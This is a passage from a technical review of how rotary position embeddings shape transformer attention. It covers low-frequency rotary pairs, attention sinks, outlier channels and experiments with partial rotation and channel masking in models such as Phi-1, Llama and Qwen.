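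The effect of a constant key channel can also depend on the content of the query. Suppose that the large pair in the example held only the shared offset (10, 0), and that other pairs compared content. A query of (2, 0) in the large pair would lower the score of a token 4,000 positions back by 2.10 relative to a nearby one. A query of (4, 0) would lower it by 4.19, one of (0, 0) would leave it unchanged, and one of (−2, 0) would raise it by 2.10. The head could thus vary the effect of distance from query to query. It could also vary the score gap between ordinary tokens and an attention sink whose key lies near the origin, because the deviation of such a key is about −μ and the query's product with μ therefore sets the gap.

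A channel with a large shared part can also have a large deviation. Suppose an outlier channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across tokens, while the other channels in the head have a standard deviation of 1. The shared part makes up 96% of the outlier channel's squared size, but the channel still varies twice as much between tokens as any other. A large query entry in the same channel would amplify the difference. r_1 and R can both be high in a head with an outlier channel like this.

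Du and colleagues report that token-dependent spikes remain in the keys after they subtract the fixed mean. They suppress these spikes by mixing each key's channels so that no single channel stands out. Omitting this step increased the divergence in Qwen3-4B's predictions by 74% on the retrieval test and 45% on the mathematics problems. These increases can't be attributed to token content alone, because subtracting a fixed mean also leaves behind the shared offset's rotation in the faster-rotating channel pairs.

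A more direct measurement would split each outlier entry into the mean of its channel and the token's departure from that mean. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) does this for the largest 0.1% of a model's activations. Early in training, most of these entries are large mainly because of the token's departure from the mean, but by late training many are large mainly because of the mean itself. The analysis covers activations in general, not attention keys. The measurements of keys describe whole heads or rotary pairs instead of single outlier channels.

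## How low-frequency pairs shift attention with distance and support attention sinks

The shared offset gives each head a curve of scores over distance that does not depend on the tokens' content. In a fast pair, this curve rises and falls many times within the context. In a partial-cycle pair, it can fall without returning to its starting value, and Jonasson argues that most low-frequency outliers have this shape. Such pairs also help explain attention sinks, because a key that lacks the shared offset does not get the low scores that the offset gives to other keys.

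### Rotary offset features

Let q̄ and k̄ be a head's mean query and mean key in one rotary pair before rotation, and let φ be the counterclockwise angle from q̄ to k̄. A query p tokens after a key has turned by θp more than the key has, which reduces the angle from φ to φ − θp. The pair's contribution to the mean score, before the division by √d, is

d(p) = ‖q̄‖ ‖k̄‖ cos(φ − θp)

This φ is measured from query to key, the reverse of the φ_i in earlier formulas, so the sign in front of θp is also reversed. Jonasson prints the formula with a plus sign, but the bounds below and the paper's interpretation of Phi-1's fastest pair both require a minus sign. In the heads where that pair is largest, φ is near 1 radian, and the pair turns 1 radian per token. Jonasson concludes that query and key line up at a distance of one token, but with a plus sign they would be about 2 radians apart there.

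A rotary offset feature is a pair for which d(p) < d(0) at every distance p from 1 to the context length p_max.

A pair that completes a full turn returns to its distance-zero value, so the turn must take longer than the context:

θ < 2π / p_max

This is the definition of a partial-cycle pair.

The second condition concerns the starting angle. If φ lies between 0 and π, the angle shrinks toward zero and the contribution rises at once. It falls at once only if φ is greater than π. It then reaches its minimum when φ − θp equals π, and climbs again. Since the cosine has the same value at φ and at 2π − φ, the contribution is back at its starting value after a turn of φ − (2π − φ) = 2φ − 2π. The context must end before that happens, so p_max θ < 2φ − 2π, or

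φ > π + p_max θ / 2

Because φ cannot exceed 2π, any pair that meets this condition also meets the first.

The definition sets no condition on size and does not require a negative contribution, so a pair whose query and key start out aligned and slowly separate also qualifies. For the slowest pairs, almost half of all angles satisfy the angle condition, because p_max θ / 2 is close to zero. In Phi-1, the angle must exceed 4.96 radians for pair 11 (21% of the circle) but only 3.32 radians for pair 15 (47%).

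### One head in Phi-1

Jonasson's main example is a head in Phi-1 that attends mostly to the current token and the two before it. The head's largest rotary pair is pair 12, with θ = 0.001. Over Phi-1's context of 2,048 tokens, this pair turns by 2.05 radians, about a third of a circle. The pair contributes about −35 at distance zero.

The starting angle has to exceed π + 1.024 = 4.17 radians. If it is 4.3, then cos φ is −0.40, and a contribution of −35 implies that ‖q̄‖ ‖k̄‖ is about 87. The head has 64 channels, so scores are divided by 8 before softmax.

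| Distance | Contribution of pair 12 | Change in scaled score | Effect on weight before normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −35.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −35.8 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | −39.0 | −0.49 | 0.61 |
| 500 | −69.1 | −4.26 | 1/71 |
| 1,158 | −87.3 | −6.54 | 1/690 |
| 2,048 | −55.0 | −2.50 | 1/12 |

At a distance of about 1,160 tokens, the pair alone reduces a token's weight roughly 700-fold compared with an otherwise identical token at distance zero. The reduction is smaller by the end of the context.

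The 700-fold figure depends heavily on the assumed angle φ. The largest reduction would be about 95-fold with φ at 4.2 and about 19,000-fold with φ at 4.4, because the same −35 would imply different vector lengths. In all three cases, the contribution falls to a minimum after the middle of the context and stays below its starting value to the end.

Jonasson then added up the contributions of all 16 rotary pairs, with and without pair 12. Over the first 50 tokens, leaving it out mostly shifts the curve upward, and a constant shift doesn't change the softmax output. In the worked example the shift is not quite constant, since the weight at 50 tokens is already 39% lower. At certain larger distances, the faster pairs come back into phase and their sum approaches its value at distance zero. The head would attend to tokens there without pair 12, which makes those peaks too low to matter.

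The calculation uses mean vectors and omits the 32 channels that Phi-1 does not rotate in the head. Jonasson justifies using means by showing that a pair's angle varies less between tokens when its mean vector is longer, so the means best describe the pairs that matter most. *TriAttention* gives some independent support, with a moderate correlation between such curves and actual scores in both Qwen3-8B and distilled reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

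### Tests on three models

If outliers are mostly rotary offset features, they should satisfy both bounds. Jonasson checked this for the keys of Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using three minimum lengths for the mean key vector. The table's last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of all sufficiently slow pairs that are outliers.

| Model | Minimum length | Outlier pairs | Meet frequency bound | Meet angle bound | Meet angle bound relaxed by 0.1 radian | Slow pairs that are outliers |
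|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 6 | 634 | 97% | 88% | 94% | 16% |
| Phi-1 | 9 | 252 | 99% | 94% | 98% | 6% |
| Phi-1 | 12 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | 1,242 | 95% | 72% | 84% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9 | 730 | 100% | 79% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12 | 180 | 100% | 79% | 96% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 640 | 92% | 66% | 84% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9 | 464 | 100% | 68% | 94% | 12% |
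| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12 | 352 | 100% | 74% | 97% | 9% |

These results are far from what chance would produce. Between 28% and 31% of pairs rotate slowly enough, and for those pairs the angle bound allows about a third of the circle on average. If outliers had random frequencies and angles, only 9% to 12% would meet both conditions.

In Phi-1, the largest mean length rises sharply from pair 10, which turns by 6.48 radians over the context, to pair 11, which turns by 3.64. A full turn is 6.28 radians, so the jump is where the frequency bound predicts. But Phi-1 has only 16 pairs per head, and any threshold between 3.64 and 6.48 radians would also separate these two pairs.

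The percentages for the two bounds measure recall, the share of outliers that the bounds capture. Precision, the share of captured pairs that are outliers, is low. In Llama 2, about 94% of the sufficiently slow pairs fall below even the lowest threshold. The frequency bound identifies the range in which a head is likely to have a large pair, but not which pair it will be. The percentages also do not measure any effect on the model's behavior, because Jonasson did not remove or alter a pair in a running model.

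Relaxing the bound by lowering the limit 0.1 radian adds only 1.6% of the circle, yet in DeepSeek it raises the share of outliers captured at the middle threshold from 68% to 94%. Many outliers must therefore lie within 0.1 radian below the original limit. A pair in this band returns to its starting value before the context ends, but at most 200 tokens before for a pair as fast as Phi-1's pair 12.

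There is another possible reason for angles to gather near this limit. Averaged over all distances from zero to p_max, the contribution is

‖q̄‖ ‖k̄‖ · (sin x / x) · cos(φ − x), where x = p_max θ / 2

For a partial-cycle pair, this average is lowest when φ = π + x, which is the angle bound. At that angle, the mean query and mean key point in opposite directions halfway through the context and stay as close to opposite as possible on either side. The same angle would suit a head that needed to lower the scores of ordinary keys at all distances. The clustering is therefore as consistent with a pair that supports a sink as with one that mainly suppresses distant tokens.

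### Keys that escape the negative offset

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. When no token is relevant, the head can put its weight on a sink whose value vector contributes little to the output.

In a text of more than 800 tokens, Jonasson's Phi-1 head has two sinks, the text-separator marker at position 0 and the first line break at position 204. In pair 12, their keys lie just off the origin, on the side the queries point toward, and have positive products with the mean query. All other keys lie far from the origin and have clearly negative products.

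The product of a query with a very short key is close to zero whatever the angle, so rotation barely affects it. The sink's score therefore remains steady as the text continues, while ordinary keys fall further below it. Suppose pair 12 of the worked example were the whole score, and a query attends to 800 ordinary keys, at distances 0 to 799, and to two sinks with products of exactly zero. The sinks receive about 60% of the attention. If the ordinary keys all stayed at −35, as they would without rotation, the sinks would receive 17%. With no offset, they would receive 0.25%. Most of the sinks' advantage in this example comes from the combination of a large negative offset and slow rotation.

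Wertheimer and colleagues found the same arrangement in Llama 3, measuring whole keys instead of one pair. The first token's key is unusually short, and its average dot product with later queries is the highest of any key. The most recent keys have the next highest averages. A relevant key can still draw attention away from the sink if it is roughly at right angles to the query.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, had examined the same first key in Llama-3-8B. They found that it is short but has a large cosine with the queries, and concluded that the angle, not the length, produces the sink. The two accounts can be reconciled. If the queries' dot products with ordinary keys are negative, a short first key puts its own product closer to zero and so above the others, and a favorable angle raises it a little further. If the ordinary products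 were positive, a short key would be a disadvantage. *TriAttention* shows a head with positive products, in which distant keys tend to receive more attention but the earliest token receives little because its key is short.

### Why the first token

The negative offset explains how a key that differs from the rest can become a sink, but not why the first token's key differs. *What are you sinking?* (2025) argues that rotation favors attention to the first token because the rotation matrix at the first position is the identity, which leaves that token's key unrotated. However, adding 100 to every position would rotate every key but leave all distances, and therefore all scores, unchanged.

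To test whether the identity rotation makes the first token a sink, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, gave the first key the rotation of a random later position. They used 64-token texts without the usual start marker and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. The share of such heads went from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama-2-7B and from 81.7% to 79.3% in Qwen2-7B. In Mistral-7B, which had few such heads without the start marker, it rose from 3% to 15%. These results show that the identity rotation does not make the first token a sink.

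The test provides less evidence about slow pairs. Moving a key by up to 63 positions turns even Llama 2's fastest partial-cycle pair by less than 5 degrees, so any sink that relied on such pairs would persist. A key near the origin would also be insensitive to larger rotations. Kiya and colleagues note that they changed only the first key's rotation and cannot rule out every influence of rotary embedding.

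Gu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that distance alone is not enough to produce a sink. About 90% of heads in Llama 2 and Llama 3 still had a sink at the first position when the input was a random sequence of tokens, but none did when the input was one token repeated throughout. In these models, a repeated token has the same vectors before rotation at every position, because attention averages identical values and so gives the same output everywhere. The first token is still the farthest away, but its key before rotation is the same as all the others.

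The first token normally differs from later ones, apparently because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention output always consists of its own value. Kiya and colleagues imposed this condition on the sixteenth token by forcing it to attend only to itself in every layer. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B. The effect was much weaker in Mistral, where the share rose from 4% to 15%.

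Together these results suggest that a token that does not mix in values from other tokens develops an unusual internal state, which places its key away from the main cluster. The token would then get the highest score because ordinary keys have a negative offset. No experiment has covered this whole sequence in a single model.

Sinks also form without rotary embeddings. Gu and colleagues found them in 77% of heads in GPT2-XL, which uses learned position vectors. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces sinks in GPT-2 to a learned bias that the model adds to every query. In layers 4 to 11, the positional part of the key aligns with this bias for the first token and points away from it for later tokens. These alignments have the same signs as in Phi-1's pair 12, although GPT-2 doesn't rotate its queries or keys. A head can use slow rotary pairs to point its queries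 away from ordinary keys, but models without such pairs have other ways to do this.

### When the text outgrows the training length

The arrangement works only while the query and key stay on opposite sides of the origin, which in a slow pair lasts for a limited distance. In the worked example, pair 12's contribution is back at −35 at 2,317 tokens, just past Phi-1's context length, and becomes positive at 2,729 tokens. At 4,300 tokens the mean query and mean key are aligned, and the pair adds 87 to the score of every ordinary key at that distance, so the offset works against the sink instead of protecting it.

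Wertheimer and colleagues observed this kind of collapse in Llama 3. The sink's share of attention varies between heads but is stable up to the training length of about 8,000 tokens, then falls sharply and eventually approaches zero. When they computed attention from the same vectors before rotation, the sink's share stayed roughly constant at all lengths. Each query's highest query-key product rises steadily with length, but only with rotation. They infer that the key and query clusters spread into each other until some ordinary keys score higher than the sink. As a remedy, they propose rotating only half of the channels, at higher speeds.

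The measurements cover whole heads and don't identify the pairs responsible, but the geometry narrows the possibilities. A pair set exactly at the angle bound starts to contribute positively at a distance of half the training length plus a quarter of the pair's full-turn length. In Llama 3 this distance is about 9,800 tokens for pair 40, about 20,000 for pair 45 and more than 600,000 for pair 63. A collapse that begins soon after 8,000 tokens would therefore have to come from faster pairs, including the partial-cycle pairs just past the threshold. The slowest pairs would still be lowering the attention scores of ordinary keys.

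### Slash patterns and faster pairs

The heads that Cheng and colleagues selected for their slash patterns also have nearly constant queries and keys, but in these heads the fast and medium pairs matter most. When each pair's contribution is plotted separately for a Qwen2.5-7B query at position 100, the contributions of the fastest 42 pairs vary strongly with distance, while those of the slowest 22 hardly change. At position 5,000, the faster pairs still vary more than the slower ones.

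Slash patterns also occur at long range. Using a much lower threshold, one thousandth of a head's attention, Cheng and colleagues found heads in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that favor tokens at a fixed distance between 500 and 5,000. One head in Qwen2.5's first layer does so at a distance of 937. Leaving some of the fastest pairs unrotated weakened these patterns too, while leaving slow pairs unrotated had the least effect. A preference for a distant token therefore does not have to come from a slow pair. A sharp peak at any distance needs terms that change quickly from one token to the next, which slow pairs cannot supply.

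This is consistent with the account of rotary offset features, because the two studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues excluded attention involving the first four positions, where sinks usually are. They also left only six of the 22 slow pairs unrotated, so a head's single large pair could easily have been among the other 16. And a slow pair that lowers the scores of distant tokens does not create a peak at a chosen distance. Both roles occur in Phi-1, where the fastest pair picks out the previous token in some heads and pair 12 lowers scores farther away.

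Fast pairs need a counterweight of this kind because their contributions to the attention score repeat as distance grows. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *WavePrune* that if all queries and all keys are identical, the score comes arbitrarily close to its maximum at infinitely many distances. The theorem holds for any set of frequencies, including slow ones, but it does not limit how far away these distances are. A partial-cycle pair does not complete a rotation within the training length, so it can keep the faster pairs' repeated peaks below the first one over that range.

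Slow pairs do not always suppress the repetitions of faster pairs. In a head in Qwen3-8B's first layer that attends mainly to the previous token, Du, Huang and colleagues found additional diagonal lines at many larger distances, which drew a considerable portion of the attention. Their method drops each pair from the score at distances beyond its first full turn. This removed the extra lines and, without retraining, raised scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, in four of five models. Qwen3-8B improved from 35.7 to 40.0. At a context of 32,768 tokens, pairs 40 to 63 of that model never complete a turn, so the method in its exact form does not change them. The gain therefore came from cutting off repetitions in the faster pairs that the slow pairs had not suppressed.

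## Whether low-frequency pairs carry content

A low-frequency pair can make attention vary with distance and still help a head find the right token, because the same channels also carry the differences between keys. Barbero and colleagues argue that large low-frequency pairs mainly help heads find the right token. Later work has tested parts of this argument by training models with less rotation and by deleting channels from trained models.

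### The argument from rotation speed

Suppose a head marks a relevant token by aligning the token's key with the query in one rotary pair. In Llama 2's slowest pair, 90% of the match's contribution to the score remains at a distance of 4,000 tokens. In the fastest pair, 54% remains at one token, and the contribution is almost fully negative at three. Inserting a word or two between the tokens can therefore turn a match in the fastest pair into a mismatch, which is why Barbero and colleagues consider fast pairs poorly suited to carrying meaning.

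*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for each context length, because a model's ability to attend more to similar tokens than to random ones decays with distance. If the base is too small, a model can keep a low perplexity and still fail to retrieve information from far back in the context.

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested the argument on a toy attention head that had to return the value belonging to a query from a random selection of keys and values. When they trained the head with rotation, its fastest channels stayed small. Deleting those channels barely changed the loss, while deleting the slowest ones raised it greatly. A head trained without rotation showed no such difference. Position doesn't help with this task, so the slow channels must have held content.

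Trained language models also tend to have large norms in slow pairs. The large norms that Barbero and colleagues found begin at about pair 102 of 128 in Gemma 7B and pair 40 of 64 in Llama 3.1 8B, whose base is 50 times as large. By the standard formula, these pairs complete a turn in roughly 10,000 and 23,000 tokens. The large norms therefore seem to occur in pairs below a certain speed rather than in a fixed share of the head, and a larger base puts more pairs below that speed.

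Gemma's first layer has two position-based heads, which rely on fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. Barbero and colleagues proved that a single head without rotation cannot learn either pattern. If a text consists of a start marker and the same token twice, the two copies have identical keys without rotation, so they get equal weight and neither can receive more than half. With rotation, a head can learn either pattern if its vectors are long enough and suitably aligned. Fast pairs would then handle position, and slow pairs would carry meaning.

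### What the norms leave open

The evidence that low-frequency pairs carry content is weaker than the evidence that high-frequency pairs carry position, because a pair's norm only caps its contribution to the attention score. The same is true of whole vectors. For one token in Gemma's head 8, the query and key lengths allow a score of up to 79, but the actual score was 5 with the token's own key and 35 with the previous token's. A large norm in a low-frequency pair could reflect a strong content match, or a contribution that is the same for every key and that softmax therefore cancels. Barbero and colleagues conjecture that Gemma uses its low-frequency bands as "information channels".

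They also found nearly the same distribution of query norms for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. A shared offset would produce this result, but so would channels that carry different content in each text.

Their most detailed example of a low-frequency band comes from a head that attends to an apostrophe if one immediately precedes the current token, and otherwise to the start marker. The dominant low-frequency pair is pair 118, counting from zero. In this pair, every token except the start marker has a query vector of about (−4.1, 11.3) and a key vector of about (11.2, −3.5), and their dot product is −85.5. The start marker's key is about (−2.5, 1.3), and its dot product with the same query is +24.9. After division by √256 = 16, the start marker's product is 6.9 higher than an ordinary token's, enough to give it about a thousand times the attention weight.

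Barbero and colleagues call this band semantic because it responds to a token's identity and hardly at all to its position. However, it separates only the start marker from everything else, since ordinary tokens all have nearly the same vectors in the pair. Barbero and colleagues attribute the detection of the apostrophe to the high-frequency pairs.

The pair also appears to meet Jonasson's definition of a rotary offset feature. If the coordinates follow the order that the rotation code uses, the angle from query to key is 4.06 radians, just above the 3.98 required for a context of 8,192 tokens. The pair's contribution would fall from −85 to −141 at about 4,500 tokens and still be −102 at the end of the context. The example therefore fits the offset reading better than the content reading.

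### Why slow pairs become unreliable

Over a long enough distance, even a very low-frequency pair rotates far enough to disrupt a match between a query and a key. Barbero and colleagues proved that in a long enough text, some arrangements of the tokens prevent a head with a single rotary pair from keeping nearly all its attention on a target token.

The proof relies on the fact that a token with more than half the attention must have the highest score. The rotation angle per token is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so over a long enough text the pair comes arbitrarily close to every angle. If the target's score is zero or negative, all other scores must be negative, and one of those tokens can overtake the target if it is moved to a distance where its score is positive. If the target's score is positive, moving the target can make its score negative. If it still has the highest score,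 another token can then overtake it in the same way.

The theorem guarantees only that the head fails for some arrangement of the tokens, and it doesn't specify the length at which this happens. Gemma's pair 118 takes about 15,300 tokens to rotate half a turn, nearly twice the model's context length. The argument also applies to any score that a slow pair produces, including a shared offset that supports an attention sink, so it does not establish whether the pair carries content.

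*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* measures the instability in trained models. It compares a query's scores for two keys at the same distance, and counts a semantic reversal when rotation alone changes which key scores higher. The shared offset adds the same amount to both scores, so the comparison depends only on how the keys differ. As distance varies, fast pairs add noise-like fluctuations that make reversals more likely. Slow pairs are steadier, but their scores change too little from one token to the next to tell neighboring positions apart. Under certain conditions, a given comparison must have at least one of these problems beyond some context length.

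Adjusting the fast pairs in selected heads, without retraining, improved accuracy in 63% of 49 task settings for Qwen3-8B and 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The largest gains were 20 and 25 percentage points. These figures use the best of several adjustments, selected on the same examples used for scoring, so an adjustment chosen in advance would probably help less. Reasoning tasks were prone mainly to reversals. Retrieval among many similar keys suffered more from insensitivity to position, so retrieval requires more than stable slow pairs.

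### Stopping the slowest pairs

If slow pairs carry content, their rotation is a defect, and a model should do at least as well without it. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of pairs, at their usual speeds, and leaves the rest unrotated. Ordinary partial rotation instead spreads the full range of speeds over the rotated channels, so it keeps some slow pairs.

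They trained Gemma 2B models from scratch, separately on English Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following examples. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. The table shows validation perplexity. The rotary base is 10,000 except where noted.

| Rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| All pairs | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
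| All pairs, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| Fastest 75% (0.75-RoPE) | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest 25% (0.25-RoPE) | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| All but the fastest 25% | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Ordinary partial rotation, 75% | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |

Stopping rotation in the slowest quarter of pairs lowered perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia and by 0.01% on FlanV2, the latter too small to count as an improvement. On Wikipedia, even stopping the fastest quarter did slightly better than full rotation. With only one published value per setting, such differences are hard to distinguish from chance variation between runs. The results are stronger evidence that rotating the slowest quarter is unnecessary than that it is harmful. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity may not predict performance on other tasks and that longer contexts need testing.

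With this base and context, partial-cycle pairs make up the slowest 22% of each head, so 0.75-RoPE stops rotating all of them. None can then act as a rotary offset feature, yet the model predicts text at least as well as with standard RoPE. Either the distance-dependent part of the offset matters little at this length, or the pairs that still rotate can replace it. An unrotated pair can still hold a constant offset that favors a sink.

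Khan and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the share of rotated channels. Rotating 10% or more gave nearly the same final loss as rotating all channels. The 10% setting began to do slightly worse at a sequence length of 8,192, and the results were a little more spread out in the larger model. Rotating only two channels per head, or none, gave a higher loss.

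These results seem to conflict with 0.25-RoPE, which did worse than full rotation, probably because it keeps only the fast pairs. Its slowest rotating pair completes a turn in about 60 tokens, whereas ordinary partial rotation at 25% also includes medium and slow speeds. A head may therefore need only a few rotating channels but a wide range of speeds.

The best range may also differ between heads. *AdaRoPE* (2026), which learns rotation frequencies and scaling, had higher average accuracy on language-understanding tests than Barbero and colleagues' partial rotation in all four model designs tested.

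### Rotating half the channels

Perplexity depends mostly on nearby text, so it is a weak test of long-range matching. Wertheimer and colleagues tested retrieval more directly. They trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, with a context length of 4,096 tokens. They then evaluated the models on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks such as finding planted facts and counting words. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

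| Method | 1B, 4k | 1B, 8k | 1B, 16k | 3B, 4k | 3B, 8k | 3B, 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rotation | 39.72 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 46.19 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Half the channels | 43.07 | 0.14 | 0 | 51.28 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| All channels, no partial-cycle pairs | 16.04 | 7.60 | 2.37 | 28.02 | 14.31 | 5.14 |
| YaRN | 40.24 | 35.55 | 30.25 | 43.90 | 45.09 | 40.14 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.15 | 35.64 | 30.83 | 44.86 | 43.39 | 42.00 |

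Rotating half the channels instead of all of them raised accuracy at 4k by 3.4 points in the 1B model and 5.1 in the larger one. The 1B model's gain may really be 2.8, because the fully rotated model's score of 10.24 on one question-answering task is probably a misprint for 17. The same number appears as its score on another task, and this is the only task at 4k where its score differs from that of its YaRN version.

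The two models also improved on different tasks. In the 1B model, accuracy at finding the most common words rose from 22% to 49%, but accuracy at retrieving several values for one key fell from 23% to 12%. In the 3B model, accuracy at retrieving several values rose from 40% to 59%, while accuracy at finding common words barely changed. With one model per setting, the average gain is suggestive, but the task scores do not show a particular skill improving.

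Both the fully and the half-rotated models collapse at 8k. Half rotation keeps some channels stable at any length, but it still includes slow pairs that reach angles not seen in training once the text exceeds the training length. YaRN avoids this problem by rescaling the rotation speeds of an already trained model. RoPE-ID, Wertheimer and colleagues' design, avoids it during training. It rotates half the channels at speeds between one turn per 32 tokens and one per 2,048, so every rotating pair completes at least two turns within the training context. In longer texts, it also multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows slowly with length, to keep attention from spreading too thinly.

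The two methods performed about equally well on RULER, although YaRN needed the final text length in advance. On LongBench, a collection of more realistic long-text tasks, RoPE-ID did better at 1B and YaRN at 3B for texts longer than the training context. Reducing the rotated share further, to a quarter, raised the 1B RoPE-ID model's RULER scores at all three lengths. With an eighth rotated, accuracy was highest at 4k (46.3%) but fell to 2.2% at 16k.

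The model whose channels all rotate fast gives the clearest evidence that stable channels matter. It scored 16% on RULER at 4k, compared with 39% for RoPE-ID, which leaves half its channels unrotated. On three short commonsense tests, it scored less than a point below the model with full rotation. Long-range retrieval evidently needs channels that change little with distance, and a model can learn to use unrotated channels this way.

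The gain from unrotated channels does not show that the outliers in existing models carry content. A model trained with unrotated channels can learn to match content there even if a fully rotated model uses its large low-frequency pairs for something else. The gain also may not come entirely from content, because unrotated channels let a head keep ordinary keys separated from its queries at any distance between tokens, which protects the attention sink. Wertheimer and colleagues use this effect to explain why RoPE-ID works on long texts.

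Released models don't resolve this question either, because they show that partial rotation works but not what the slow channels of other models contain. Besides the partly rotated models already mentioned, Khan and colleagues list GPT-J, which rotates 25% of its channels, and Nemotron-4-340B and GLM-4.5, which rotate half. The 25% figure in GPT-NeoX came from small experiments, apparently with a 124-million-parameter model trained on 82 million tokens, and later developers adopted it.

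### Deleting slow channels from retrieval heads

Experiments on trained models address this more directly. Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy information from earlier in the text. Chiang and Yogatama selected such heads in three models and masked some of each head's 128 channels while the models answered questions using 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three positions of the document with the answer.

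| Model | Unmasked | Fastest 32 masked | Slowest 16 masked | Slowest 32 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.1 | 53.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 56.7 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.7 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |

Chiang and Yogatama number the channels from fastest to slowest, but these models store them in a different order. If the masking followed storage order instead, the last 16 channels would still belong to the 16 slowest pairs, so the contrast would hold.

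In Llama, the effect of masking the slowest 16 channels depended strongly on the distance between the answer and the question. Accuracy fell from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document, but rose from 49% to 52% when it was in the last one, next to the question. OLMo-2 showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and Qwen2.5 lost accuracy at every position. Faster pairs may be able to match content over short distances. Alternatively, slow pairs may help distant tokens compete with nearby ones, regardless of the tokens' content.

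*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* adds controls to this experiment. When intact, OLMo-2-7B perfectly recalled a random passphrase hidden in 4,096 tokens of book text. Zeroing the 32 slowest channels in each of 30 retrieval heads reduced recall to 18%, while zeroing 32 random channels left it at 98%. Zeroing the 16 slowest channels per head reduced recall to 89%, while zeroing the 16 fastest left it at 100%. Zeroing the same slow channels in other heads from the same layers had no effect. The effect had the same direction in all five models tested, from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, once the intervention covered enough of their retrieval heads.

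Zeroing a slow channel removes both its shared offset and its token-specific part, and losing the offset could do damage by itself. Without pair 118, for example, ordinary tokens in Gemma's apostrophe head would score at least 5.3 higher and the start marker 1.6 lower, so the head would default to the start marker less reliably. But in OLMo-2, zeroing the 16 slowest channels raised perplexity on plain text by only 0.9%, which suggests that the heads were not badly disrupted in general. Removing an equal offset from every ordinary key also doesn't change how much higher the passphrase scores than the surrounding text. Slow channels in OLMo-2's retrieval heads therefore probably carry token-specific information. The case is less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where the same intervention raised perplexity by 10%.

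Slow channels are not the same as outlier channels, though. Recall in OLMo-2 was 98% with 8 channels zeroed, 89% with 16, and 18% with 32. This looks more like information spread over a band of channels than information held in one very large pair. Neither study reported which of the deleted channels were outliers. Zeroing the 16 channels with the largest query weights had no effect on recall, but this does not test outliers either, because weights alone do not determine how large a channel becomes. A closer test would replace only the largest entries with their average over tokens, which would keep the shared offset and remove the variation between tokens.

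## What happens when the largest values are overwritten

Jin and colleagues overwrote the largest query and key entries instead of a band of slow channels. Three language models then failed almost completely at word problems and at finding a number planted in the prompt, but still got most factual questions right. Jin and colleagues concluded that these massive values matter far more for contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt, than for parametric knowledge, which the model stores in its weights. The damage is too large to be noise, but its cause is less clear because the two groups of tasks differ in more than the source of the knowledge, and overwriting an entry removes its shared offset along with any content.

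### One entry per token and head

The main experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If x(i, j, k) is the query entry for token i, head j and channel k, the intervention is

x(i, j, k*) ← mean(X), where k* = argmax_k x(i, j, k)

X is the query tensor across all tokens, heads and channels. Jin and colleagues modified the keys in the same way. In a head with 128 channels, this changes one entry in 128 for every token. They did this only during prefill, arguing that also altering the generation stage would damage the model's basic ability to produce language.

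The formula does not match their definition of a massive value, which applies to a channel over the whole sequence and allows a head to have several or none. The formula picks exactly one entry per token, even in a head without outliers, and the channel can change between tokens.

The contextual tests are GSM8K (grade-school word problems), AQUA (algebra problems with five answer options), IMDB (judging whether a film review is positive or negative) and passkey retrieval (finding a random number among repeated filler sentences). The GSM8K problems are the first 1,000 in that dataset's training set, so the models may have been trained on them. The parametric tests are Cities, with 1,496 true-or-false statements about which country a city is in, and four sets of 200 yes/no questions on other topics. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after overwriting.

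| Test | Llama 3-8B | Gemma 2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.9 → 4.0 | 81.3 → 15.1 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQUA | 53.5 → 9.7 | 63.8 → 16.5 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
| Passkey of length 6, up to 128 tokens | 100 → 9 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 |
| Passkey of length 12, up to 256 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
| Passkey of length 48, up to 1,024 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
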